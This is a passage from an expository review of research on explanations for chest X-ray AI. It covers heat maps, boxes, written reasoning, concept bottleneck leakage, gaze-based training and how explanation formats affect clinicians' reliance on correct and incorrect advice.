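$$0.75 \times 85.3 + 0.25 \times 26.1 \approx 70.5 \quad\text{with example images}$$

On these figures, boxes are the better choice if the AI is right more than 25% of the time. But the figures for wrong advice come from only 429 answers. If those answers are independent, the true effect of boxes on wrong advice could range from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 6. Even with an 11-point loss, boxes would be about 3 points ahead in this experiment, but they would fall behind if the AI were right less than about 60% of the time. That could well happen with positive flags, which are often false alarms. The calculation also counts every error equally, although a missed pneumothorax can do far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

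The box helped more with the fracture (18 points) than with the oedema (9 points). This is to be expected, because much of the work in diagnosing a fracture is finding it, whereas oedema fills large parts of both lungs. With only one case of each, the difference could also be due to the particular films, and accuracy on the oedema case was already too high to rise much. Neither explanation protected physicians well when the advice was wrong. Of the 58 physicians who saw the fracture described as a nodule, eight gave the right diagnosis.

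Boxes also made physicians agree with the advice faster, measured as agreement per second spent on it, whether the advice was right or wrong. When it was wrong, physicians averaged 19.6 seconds on it with boxes and 23.5 seconds with example images. So some of the benefit of boxes may have come from quicker acceptance rather than better checking. The physicians showed no sign of noticing this, because the type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses.

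The benefit of boxes also depended on the confidence the AI displayed. Radiologists did better with boxes than with example images only when that confidence was low, while other physicians did so only when it was high. The researchers had drawn more precise boxes for the high-confidence advice, so readers could have been responding to the displayed percentage, the box or both.

The experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it doesn't show that either type of explanation is better than none. Three radiologists prepared all the boxes and example images to look like the output of a good AI system, so the explanations were plausible by design. The experiment also can't test faithfulness, because there was no classifier whose reasoning the explanations could reveal, such as reliance on a chest drain instead of the lung edge.

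### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan came much closer to testing this in 2023. They deliberately trained biased models, then showed clinicians heat maps that revealed the bias. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, and its heat maps highlighted signs of low bone density. Another model tended to report heart failure in overweight patients. Its heat map highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Neither bone density nor body fat is evidence of the diagnosis, so a clinician who understood the maps would have had good reason to ignore the predictions.

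The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who looked after hospital patients. According to The Hospitalist, each participant assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure, using their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest films. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each present. They assessed the first two patients without AI, the next six with AI predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six predictions came from biased models. The team randomly chose 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions, and the other 231 saw the predictions alone.

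Participants were right 73% of the time without AI. The table shows their accuracy with AI, as reported in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models' predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding heat maps recovered only 2.2 of those points, which was not a significant improvement. With the standard model, the maps raised accuracy by 1.5 points. If clinicians had recognised the bias, the maps should have helped much more with the biased models than with the standard one.

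Most participants apparently either missed the problem or noticed it and followed the prediction anyway, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought the maps made the problem obvious, because they showed a model "completely focused on areas of the chest X-rays unrelated to the clinical condition". The team had expected participants to see this and stop relying on the model.

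One likely reason they didn't is that a heat map shows the location of a cue but doesn't identify it. Someone who sees a red patch over a bone has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, that low density is common in old age, and that the prediction therefore depends on the patient's age. A highlighted chest drain would be much easier to interpret. In addition, 66.7% of the participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so they had little reason to look for such a pattern.

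Clinicians may also have learned to disregard strange heat maps. The comparisons with radiologists' outlines showed that even the better maps often miss the disease when the classifier is right, so a doctor who rejected every prediction with an odd map would reject many correct ones.

Jabbour's results are the best available evidence on whether a map that exposes a shortcut helps clinicians, and they are discouraging. But the participants were clinicians who treat these patients, and radiologists might understand the maps better. The study was also an online survey, and Khera and colleagues argued in an accompanying editorial that time pressure would probably make such errors worse in practice, according to AuntMinnie.

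### Heat maps in other experiments

Heat maps had little effect in mammography either. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) compared three groups of radiologists. One group saw only a suggested category for each breast, another could also open a heat map, and a third could open a heat map and a chart of case attributes, such as the lesion's shape and density. The number of errors did not differ significantly between the groups.

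The radiologists opened the heat maps in 83% of the cases where they were available, often before they looked at the AI's suggestion. They opened the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether the chart could help. Accuracy over the whole study was 78% when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The 92 radiologists were split into seven groups, including four in a separate test of attitudes to AI. With only about 13 radiologists per group on average, the study could easily have missed a small benefit from heat maps. A senior radiologist drew the heat maps by hand, so they are no better a test of faithfulness than the boxes.

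The evidence from other types of scan is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates only eight of its included studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not significant. Kayser and colleagues cite an earlier chest X-ray study in which maps showing the location of lung nodules did not improve performance.

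Heat maps lowered accuracy on abnormal examinations in one study of bone X-rays. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of the arm and hand. Participants first judged whether an image was abnormal, then saw a Grad-CAM heat map, and finally saw the AI's verdict with a confidence percentage. On abnormal examinations, average accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heat map, then rose to 72.4% after the verdict.

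Over all the examinations, participants' accuracy barely changed after they saw the heat map (52.2% before and 52.8% after). On the examinations the AI got wrong, accuracy was 62.3% before the heat map and 58.8% after, so there is no sign that the maps helped people notice errors. Accuracy fell on abnormal films, possibly because a coarse or misplaced highlight drew attention away from a fracture. Participants also saw the map before the AI verdict it was supposed to explain, so they couldn't tell whether a highlighted area counted as evidence of disease.

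This was a hard test for explanations because the AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. It was also a poor imitation of hospital work, since many participants used their phones and their initial accuracy was barely above guessing. But the study does show that people can trust an AI less and still rely on it. Average trust in the AI, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell by 0.7 during the experiment in both groups. Even after all the feedback, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points on the examinations that the AI got wrong.

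The clearest benefit of explanations came from an experiment in which none of the advice was wrong. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reused the chest films from their earlier study but gave every participant correct findings and a correct diagnosis (*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*). Some participants also saw the abnormality marked on the film. The mark raised the accuracy of doctors in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7 points, to about the level of the radiologists. It raised the radiologists' accuracy by 3.4 points, which was not significant.

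Radiologists may gain less because a written finding already tells them where to look. They were also right so often that they had little room to improve, and on the hardest case the marks seemed to help them too. This comparison includes a group that saw no explanation, which the test of boxes and example images lacked. But it can't show whether the marks help doctors catch errors, because all the advice was correct. Anything that made doctors agree with it more often would have improved their accuracy.

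### Step-by-step reasoning

Written reasoning produced the largest reported gain, which seems to contradict the results for text explanations of chest X-rays. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. The cases included CT or MRI scans rather than chest X-rays, along with a short written history. One group worked without AI, while the others received a diagnosis from GPT-4 as a short answer, five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation.

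Radiologists with the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), but this gain includes the benefit of the diagnosis itself. They were 7.2 points more accurate than those given the short answer (0.3 to 14.2). Some short answers included a brief reason, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the explanation.

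GPT-4 also diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 otherwise. Radiologists followed about 90% of its correct diagnoses, so the one extra correct case could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points. When the team kept only the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanation had no significant effect. But that analysis excludes the cases where the format most affected GPT-4's answer, and another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still found a benefit. The gain may well be real, but it is probably smaller than 7.2 points.

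Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures give this little support when reasoning is compared with the short answer. The table shows the share of GPT-4's diagnoses that radiologists followed.

| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Short answer | Step-by-step | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
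| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with the step-by-step explanation and the short answer. The main difference (second row) was that radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were more willing to accept a right diagnosis when the explanation contained errors. Kayser and colleagues saw the same advantage for text in their confusing cases. In both experiments, text seems to have helped by making people less likely to reject good advice.

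The step-by-step explanation did much better than the list of five. When the list's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still followed it 80% of the time if the explanation was wrong too, and 63.3% of the time if the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so a doctor stops considering other possibilities. Developers might otherwise expect the format to encourage careful thinking, since radiologists routinely list alternative diagnoses themselves. Length can't account for the step-by-step format's advantage, since the lists were slightly longer.

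### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. Compared with no AI, participants gained 12.2 points in the study by Spitzer and colleagues, and 4.4 points in Jabbour's study when a sound model came with heat maps. Compared with AI advice alone, the gains were 7.2 and 1.5 points.

The share of the AI's advice that was correct also varied widely between experiments. The table applies the formula for extra agreement to six of them, assuming explanations made readers agree with the AI 5 percentage points more often in each.

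| Experiment | Readers | Advice that was right | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues (2023) | Radiologists and other doctors | 100% | +5.0 points |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step | Radiologists | 80% | +3.0 points |
| Boxes and example images | Radiologists and other doctors | 75% | +2.5 points |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | Radiologists | 73% | +2.3 points |
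| Kayser and colleagues | Doctors and medical students | 70% | +2.0 points |
| Rainey and colleagues | Radiographers and students | 57% | +0.7 points |

The same explanation could therefore look very useful in the first experiment and nearly useless in the last, even if people responded to it the same way in both. The formula is only a rough guide when readers had to choose among many diagnoses, because rejecting a wrong one doesn't guarantee finding the right one. It also can't explain why the heat maps in the radiography study lowered accuracy on abnormal films.

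The tasks differed too. The text in the chest X-ray experiment described the film, so participants could check it only by reading the film, which was the task they needed help with. Many of GPT-4's reasons came from the written history. In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass behind that eye and many more in her liver. GPT-4 connected these facts to a melanoma of the eye that had spread. A radiologist could check that argument without finding anything new on the scan. Step-by-step text about a faint rib fracture would be much harder to check, so the benefit may not carry over to chest films.

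An explanation that points to the right place can help less experienced readers more, as it did the doctors in internal and emergency medicine, but a misplaced one may also reduce their accuracy more. Students' accuracy on abnormal bone X-rays fell by 12.6 points after they saw the heat maps, while qualified radiographers' accuracy fell by 3.9. The groups were small, though, and their accuracy did not differ significantly.

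Doctors' ability to catch errors may depend most on whether a radiologist or a model produced the explanation. A radiologist who has to illustrate a wrong diagnosis will usually choose the area that best supports it, so nearly every error in such an experiment comes with a misleading explanation. Real heat maps are often visibly wrong, and in the chest X-ray experiment this sometimes helped people reject bad advice. Experiments with hand-drawn explanations may therefore underestimate how often a poor explanation would make a doctor doubt the advice. They probably also overestimate how much explanations help when the advice is right, because a real Grad-CAM map of a rib fracture is far less precise than a radiologist's box.

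Explanations from a real model are not necessarily faithful either. Kayser and colleagues had radiologists score how accurately each explanation described the X-ray, which doesn't show whether it reflected what the classifier had used. Only Jabbour and colleagues deliberately built a shortcut into a model and showed participants maps of it, and their participants weren't radiologists. None of these experiments measured how often radiologists rejected a diagnosis when a faithful map showed them a shortcut they would recognise, such as a chest drain highlighted for a diagnosis of pneumothorax.

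## Should models use radiologists' features, and can they?

An explanation added to a finished classifier can describe the film accurately but be wrong about how the classifier reached its result. One way to avoid this is to build the signs radiologists use into the model, so that it reports oedema because it has found septal lines and haze around the hila. Researchers disagree about whether models should have to work this way, and the methods for making them do so are only partly successful.

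### Models that people can follow from the start

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for building the explanation into the model. If a separate explanation matched a model perfectly, a hospital could discard the model and use the explanation instead. So an explanation of a model too complicated to follow must be wrong for some patients, and the doctor can't tell which ones. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's answers may give the wrong reasons. For example, patients with large hearts often get portable films, so the rule "portable film, so oedema" might predict a classifier's output very well even if the classifier actually used heart size.

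Rudin also objects that heat maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one of the paper's examples, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map of the evidence for "flute" for the same picture.

A third argument is that if doctors can see which factors a model has counted, they can add information the model never received. This might reduce the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists.

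Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, calling the trade-off a myth. She argues that limited data usually allow many different models to fit about equally well, and that a large set of good models probably includes some that people can understand. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and correcting the data led to significant improvements.

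That argument is most convincing for data such as age or number of previous arrests, where each variable already means something, whereas a single pixel of a chest X-ray has no meaning on its own. For images, Rudin recommends prototype networks, which store small patches of training images as typical examples. To assess oedema, such a network might compare each part of a new film with a stored patch of septal lines and a stored patch of hilar haze, then add up the weighted similarities. The doctor would see the matching patches side by side, and the network would calculate its result from those same similarities. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on, but the worked example is identifying birds.

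The weak point is that a doctor could misunderstand what "similar" means, even if the sum of the similarity scores is faithful. Learned filters measure the similarity, so two patches might match because both contain the edge of a drain, while the doctor assumes they match because of the lung edge beside it. Work on chest X-rays does provide some support for Rudin, though. Attri-Net, which computes its answers from its own maps, gave the most consistent results when researchers planted shortcuts.

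### Testing instead of explaining

The opposing view is that hospitals should judge a model by how well it works and stop requiring an explanation for each answer. Medicine often proceeds this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. By contrast, surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because a plausible theory supported them, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well.

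The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026) calls for qualified experts to certify a system's performance against established knowledge and real outcomes. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which can rest on consistent results even if nobody understands how the system works. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* makes a similar case for medicine. It warns that doctors can wrongly trust a model when its explanation matches what they already believe, and can dismiss a sound model when it doesn't. It recommends basing trust on validation and on impact studies, which measure whether a model improves decisions.

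The first half of that warning fits the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, where accurate-looking text made doctors more likely to accept wrong advice. Afroogh and colleagues criticise only explanations that developers add to a finished model to win users' trust. They exempt models that are interpretable from the start, and they accept that explanation tools can help developers find bugs. They and Rudin therefore reject much the same thing and disagree mainly about what should replace it.

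Validation can only reveal failures that occur on the test films. Testers can expose reliance on drains or portable films by reporting results separately for untreated pneumothorax and for oedema on PA films, but only if they already suspect these shortcuts. Heat maps or images with findings erased may help developers identify shortcuts to test for, even if they are of little use to a doctor reading one film.

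Validation also measures a model's average performance, which doesn't show whether it is right about a particular patient. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding of a system, make clinicians working with AI more accurate, and help them justify their decisions. This is a reasonable hope, but the experiments on explanations gave it only mixed support.

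### Signals that radiologists can't see

Neither position resolves what to do about a model that uses real evidence no radiologist can perceive. Ordinary knee X-rays, for example, show cartilage and the menisci (pads inside the joint) poorly or not at all, so doctors usually need an MRI to assess them. But Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference of MRI-defined cartilage and meniscal* that deep learning can infer damage to both from standard X-rays of people with early knee osteoarthritis.

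If a hospital allowed models to use only the signs radiologists use, it would lose this kind of information. It can also check a model's answer against the MRI scan, which is independent, without seeing the signal itself. Researchers could do the same for early oedema by comparing a classifier's output with CT or the measured pressure in the lung veins.

However, agreement with MRI doesn't show what information the model used. Older and heavier people are more likely to have damaged knees, and a network might estimate age and weight from the bones and soft tissue. The matched comparison that revealed the hip fracture model's weakness would be a good test here too. If the knee model still worked among people of the same age and weight, with X-rays from the same scanner, it would probably be detecting something about the joint.

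Accepting signals that only a classifier can detect seems right in principle, but they need more testing than signs radiologists can see. Radiologists will notice if a new scanner makes septal lines harder to see, but if it removes a faint texture that only the classifier can detect, the first indication may be a series of missed diagnoses. A classifier's use of patients' race could go unnoticed in the same way.

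### What radiologists say they want

Radiologists mostly say they want explanations. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 residents at hospitals in one metropolitan area, and 42 of the 46 said explainability was necessary for trusting a model.

Yet most respondents also said a model that consistently performed as well as radiologists could still have a place in their work without explainability. The two answers are compatible if respondents distinguished trust from reliance, as Afroogh and colleagues recommend. When asked how they would evaluate a model's output, respondents ranked the model's performance first, its confidence second and the quality of its explanations third.

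The answers about what counts as an explanation are more useful to developers. Among senior radiologists, 86% wanted the model to base its prediction on relevant features and 79% wanted heat maps, compared with 70% and 65% of residents. The groups differed most on standardised terms and scoring systems, such as the BI-RADS categories for mammograms, which 86% of the senior radiologists and none of the residents chose. A gap that wide is odd, and the senior group had only about 14 people. Most respondents worked mainly with CT and MRI, so their preferences may not apply exactly to chest X-rays.

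The survey measures attitudes, which did not predict the effects of explanations well in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues. The senior radiologists in the survey seem to have recognized part of the difficulty. Bias in the training data was a major concern for 86% of them, but only half thought an explainable model would be better at revealing it, and the other half were unsure.

### Predicting the signs before the diagnosis

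A concept bottleneck model comes closest to what these radiologists asked for. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models (2022)* describes the design, which uses two models in sequence. The first uses the image to predict named concepts, which for a chest film would be signs. The second produces the diagnosis from those predictions alone. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation (2026)* applies the design to chest films.

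Suppose a model for oedema uses four signs. The first part of the model scores each sign between 0 and 1, and the second multiplies each score by a fixed weight.

| Sign | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal lines | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Haze around the hila | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Full upper-lobe vessels | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The contributions add up to 5. The model subtracts 3, because most films don't show oedema, and converts the result *z* into a probability:

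$$z = 5 - 3 = 2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} \approx 0.88$$

A radiologist who looks at the lung bases and finds no septal lines can change that score to 0. The total falls to 3, *z* falls to 0, and the probability of oedema drops to 50%. The radiologist could also lower the heart score if the portable view has made the heart look bigger than it is.

In a concept bottleneck model, the score for septal lines is an input to the diagnosis, so changing that score changes the result unless its weight is zero. A vision-language model, by contrast, may give the same answer after somebody edits its written reasoning.

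But the guarantee covers only the second step. An ordinary network still produces the sign scores, and it may learn to give septal (Kerley B) lines a high score whenever it detects a portable film. The diagnosis would then still depend on a shortcut, even though the explanation names a sign that radiologists use. A radiologist could catch this by checking the film, but the lines are fine and easily missed, and a doctor who needed help with the diagnosis may also need help identifying them.

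A team would also need radiologists to label the signs on thousands of films, because CheXpert's 14 labels include an enlarged heart and an effusion but not septal lines or vessel size. Those radiologists would sometimes disagree. For rib fractures, a model that predicts "cortical break" and then "fracture" explains very little, because the main sign, a break in the cortex, is practically the diagnosis itself. Marking the location of the fracture would help the doctor more than naming the sign.

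### How sign scores leak

A subtler problem is leakage, in which the sign scores carry information that the signs themselves don't contain. To see how, take two patients who have none of the four signs. The correct scores are all 0, which gives *z* = −3 and a 5% probability of oedema. Now suppose that the first part of the model gives every sign a score of 0.2 when the film is portable and 0 when it isn't. A score of 0.2 still looks like "absent" to a doctor, but the four small scores together add

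$$0.2 \times (2.5 + 2.0 + 1.0 + 1.0) = 1.3$$

to *z*, and the probability rises to 15%. The model has tripled the chance of oedema because of the view, although its explanation shows no sign of oedema at all.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* describes a simpler demonstration with handwritten digits. The model had to decide whether a digit was odd or even using only two concepts, one for the digit 3 and one for the digit 4. With perfect yes-or-no labels, it would get every 3 and 4 right and have to guess on the other eight digits, so it should be right about 60% of the time. With scores between 0 and 1, it can do better. A 7 may look slightly more like a 3 than an 8 does, and the step that predicts odd or even from the scores can learn to use such differences.

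Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in the oedema example, because 0.2 would become 0. But it would also discard legitimate uncertainty, because a faint septal line scored at 0.51 would count as much as an obvious one scored at 0.99.

Researchers measure leakage by comparing the model's scores with the true labels. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models (2025)* bases its measures on mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In its simplest form, the leakage for sign *i* is

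$$I(\hat{c}_i;\,y) - I(c_i;\,y)$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the model's score, $c_i$ is the true label and *y* is the diagnosis. If the model's score for septal lines predicts oedema better than real septal lines do, the score must contain something else. A negative result, as *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models (2025)* points out, means that the model hasn't learned the sign properly. That paper deals with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury that also fills the lungs with fluid.

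The score for one sign can also leak information about another. For example, the score for an enlarged heart might reveal whether there is an effusion. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that such leakage allows a model to diagnose well even when it predicts individual signs badly. A high AUROC for oedema does not therefore show that the sign scores are right.

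Accurate signs don't rule out leakage either. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer? (2025)* makes this point, and adds that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly harm performance. It proposes testing the signs that should matter least. Suppose a model's list of signs includes healed rib fractures, which are little help in predicting oedema. If a simple classifier can predict oedema much better from the model's score for healed fractures than from the true fracture labels, the score contains information about something other than fractures.

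Another test shuffles the sign labels among the training films, so that each film gets another patient's signs, and then retrains the model. The labels now contain no information about the film or the diagnosis, so a model that still diagnoses well must be passing the information by another route, which is called leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models (2026)* ran this test and found no evidence of leakage in its own model. A rival design leaked strongly because its final step read the diagnosis from the fine detail of the scores.

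Some models let the final step use information beyond the named signs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models (2026)* reports that forcing such a model to use the signs alone can substantially reduce its performance. This could happen with asymmetrical oedema, which a model restricted to the four signs above cannot represent. Developers can add more signs, which requires more labelling, or let some extra information through and accept that the explanation is incomplete. Rudin may be right that this trade-off isn't inevitable, but for X-rays it depends heavily on whether the list of signs is complete.

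The leakage tests also don't measure what doctors would do with the scores. Doctors can correct a wrong sign only if they check it, and the experiments with written explanations suggest that many wouldn't.

### Training on where radiologists look

Other methods leave the model's structure alone and add radiologists' behaviour to the training. The most direct version penalises a classifier when its heat map falls outside a radiologist's outline:

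$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j}\left(M_{ij} - R_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here *M* is the model's map, *R* is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it, and λ sets the weight of the match. Ketabi and colleagues recommend this general kind of adjustment.

Because the penalty applies to the map, a network could improve its map by moving its strongest responses inside the outline while still using a drain outside it to reach its answer. Researchers could check for this by hiding the outlined region or the drain and seeing whether the answer changes. Outlines also take radiologists time to draw, and 64% of the survey's respondents said they would use a model that matched radiologists even if it marked no regions.

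Gaze is easier to collect, because an eye tracker can record it during ordinary work. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Following the Diagnostic Trace*, built a network called VCC-Net that learns from gaze or from the movements of a mouse. One part learns to predict where a radiologist would look on a new film, so nobody has to track a radiologist's eyes once training is over. The other part divides the film into regions and links each region to those most like it, then combines information along the links to reach a diagnosis. It measures how alike two regions are with

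$$D = D_{\text{features}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{attention}}$$

where the first term compares what the regions look like and the second compares how much attention a radiologist would pay to them. The best value of α was 2.

The system therefore uses predicted attention in its diagnosis and doesn't just display it. Setting α to 0 lowered accuracy at detecting pneumothorax from 88.4% to 83.2%, the same as for the classifier with no attention. The next table compares different kinds of attention.

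| Attention supplied to the classifier | Pneumothorax, accuracy | Tuberculosis, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| Random | 82.4% | 90.9% |
| Radiologists' own | 86.0% | 91.3% |
| Predicted by the model | 88.4% | 92.4% |
| Predicted and radiologists' own | 88.8% | 92.6% |

In the random row, random attention produced about 2.5 of the 4 points gained on the tuberculosis films, so most of that improvement didn't depend on where radiologists look. Random attention didn't help on the pneumothorax films, which is better evidence for the method. But the pneumothorax accuracies are all multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests a test set of 250 films, and the gain of 5.2 points would then amount to 13 films. The AUROC rose only from 0.849 to 0.861. With radiologists' own attention it was 0.848, no better than with none.

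The model was more accurate with predicted attention than with radiologists' actual attention, so the most accurate version was not the one that followed radiologists most closely. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to radiologists sometimes looking at normal structures that they find suspicious, whereas the predictions concentrate more consistently on disease.

Training a network on radiologists' gaze won't necessarily prevent the drain shortcut, either. Radiologists have to check tube placement, so a network that copies their attention could learn to focus on the drain too. Testing VCC-Net on pneumothoraces without drains would show whether it had learned to do this. Wu and colleagues trained and tested the network within each of three collections of films, but didn't test it at an unfamiliar hospital or study doctors using it.

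*Seeing Through Experts Eyes* describes GazeX, a vision-language model that learns the order of radiologists' gaze as well as its location. The team trained it on more than 30,000 frames of eye-tracking data from five radiologists to produce each finding together with the area where a radiologist would look for it. They compared it with Qwen2-VL, which they trained to draw boxes from the same kind of gaze data but without the rest of the gaze training. When both models received the correct findings and had to predict where a radiologist would look, GazeX's positions correlated with the radiologists' at 0.63 both horizontally and vertically, compared with 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically for Qwen2-VL.

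The gap was also large in a group of less common findings that included fracture and pneumothorax, with vertical correlations of 0.83 and 0.41. This is encouraging for small findings. But the task gave the model the name of the finding, so a model could do fairly well without finding the abnormality in that patient, by learning that effusions are at the bases of the lungs and pneumothoraces near the top.

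The gaze training also improved the reports. They became less accurate when the team removed parts of the training, so it must have changed what the model computes, not just the boxes it draws. That still doesn't show that a particular finding in a report came from the area marked beside it. Hiding the marked area from the model would be a much stronger test of the team's claim that the marked regions are evidence a doctor can verify.

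After training on reports from one collection, MIMIC-CXR, GazeX achieved the best reported score for clinical accuracy on a separate collection, IU X-ray. The team says it hasn't yet measured the model's effect on doctors' speed, missed findings or false alarms.

### Training on how radiologists reason

Sharma and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of training methods, using radiologists' spoken reasoning from CheXthought. They trained four copies of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on the same films and varied only the accompanying data. The first copy received the hospital reports, the second received reasoning written by GPT 5.2, and the third received the radiologists' reasoning. The fourth received the radiologists' reasoning and the positions of their cursors as they spoke. The team tested all four copies on 300 films from the NIH and 300 from MIMIC, neither of which had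 supplied training films. Half the films in each set were normal.

| Training material | Accuracy, NIH | Accuracy, MIMIC | Accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.0% | 29.7% | 40.3% |
| GPT 5.2's reasoning | 28.3% | 21.7% | 25.0% |
| Hospital reports | 57.7% | 43.3% | 50.5% |
| Radiologists' reasoning | 64.3% | 40.3% | 52.3% |
| Radiologists' reasoning and cursor positions | 66.3% | 59.0% | 62.7% |

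Because half the films were normal, a model that called every film normal would score 50%. Training on radiologists' reasoning alone gave a score little better than that, or than training on ordinary hospital reports. Training the model to imitate GPT 5.2 made it much worse.

Adding cursor positions raised accuracy by 10.4 points, almost entirely on the MIMIC films. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Accuracy on normal MIMIC films rose from 35.3% to 68.7%, but on abnormal ones only from 45.3% to 49.3%. The model was slightly ahead of MedGemma 1.5 at 58.5%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. So this kind of training didn't visibly reduce accuracy, though it didn't produce a model a hospital could use unsupervised.

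The explanations improved too. Three radiologists scored them from 1 to 5. On the NIH films, the two models trained on radiologists' reasoning averaged 4.69 and 4.50 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.53 for the original model. The version with cursor positions did best on location. When series of films were shown in reverse order, that version also described the course of the disease correctly in 87% of them, far more often than MedGemma did.

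It is harder to tell whether the model now uses the features radiologists use. In the team's masking test, both versions trained on radiologists' reasoning rarely reported a finding once its region was blacked out. This suggests that their answers depend on the right part of the film, although the black rectangles may simply have made them report fewer findings. The cursor positions made no significant difference to the results of this test.

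The team also compared Grad-CAM heat maps from the two versions with the areas radiologists had marked on 300 new films. Training on cursor positions had raised accuracy most, but it did not bring the maps closer to the radiologists' marks overall. The average correlation fell from 0.083 to −0.004. It fell for oedema and pneumothorax, among others, and rose for consolidation and atelectasis. Grad-CAM may be a poor guide to what this type of model uses, as it seemed to be for the vision transformer. The cursor positions may also have taught the model something useful other than where to look.

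Sharma and colleagues also gave untrained models radiologists' search paths as written hints. On films where Qwen had missed every abnormality, the narrowest search paths led it to a correct finding 70% of the time, compared with 12% for random positions. For MedGemma, the figures were 76% and 41%. If those paths came from people who had read the same films, they may have revealed part of the answer, because readers look longer at diseased areas. On normal films that the models had already read correctly, the hints added 0.3 to 1.2 false findings per film.

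## What reduces overreliance in practice?

Most hospitals buy their software ready-made and can't change how the developer trained it, but they can control when doctors see its advice, how much of it they see, and how often someone checks whether it was right. Researchers have rarely run the most important test of these measures, which is to give doctors wrong advice and count how often they accept it.

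### Reading the film first

One simple way to reduce overreliance is to have doctors record their own reading before they see the software's output. A doctor who has already written "no pneumothorax" has a reason to look again if the software flags one, whereas a doctor who sees the flag first may just look for something to support it.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested whether radiologists rely less on AI if they record a provisional answer before seeing its advice. The 19 participants were veterinary radiologists reading animal X-rays, so the results may not apply exactly to human patients. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first didn't make them slower.

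So reading first seems to reduce reliance in general, not just overreliance. Agreeing 5 percentage points less often with an AI that is right 90% of the time would lower overall accuracy by 4 points, according to the earlier formula for agreement. The same change would improve accuracy on positive flags if more than half of them were false alarms.

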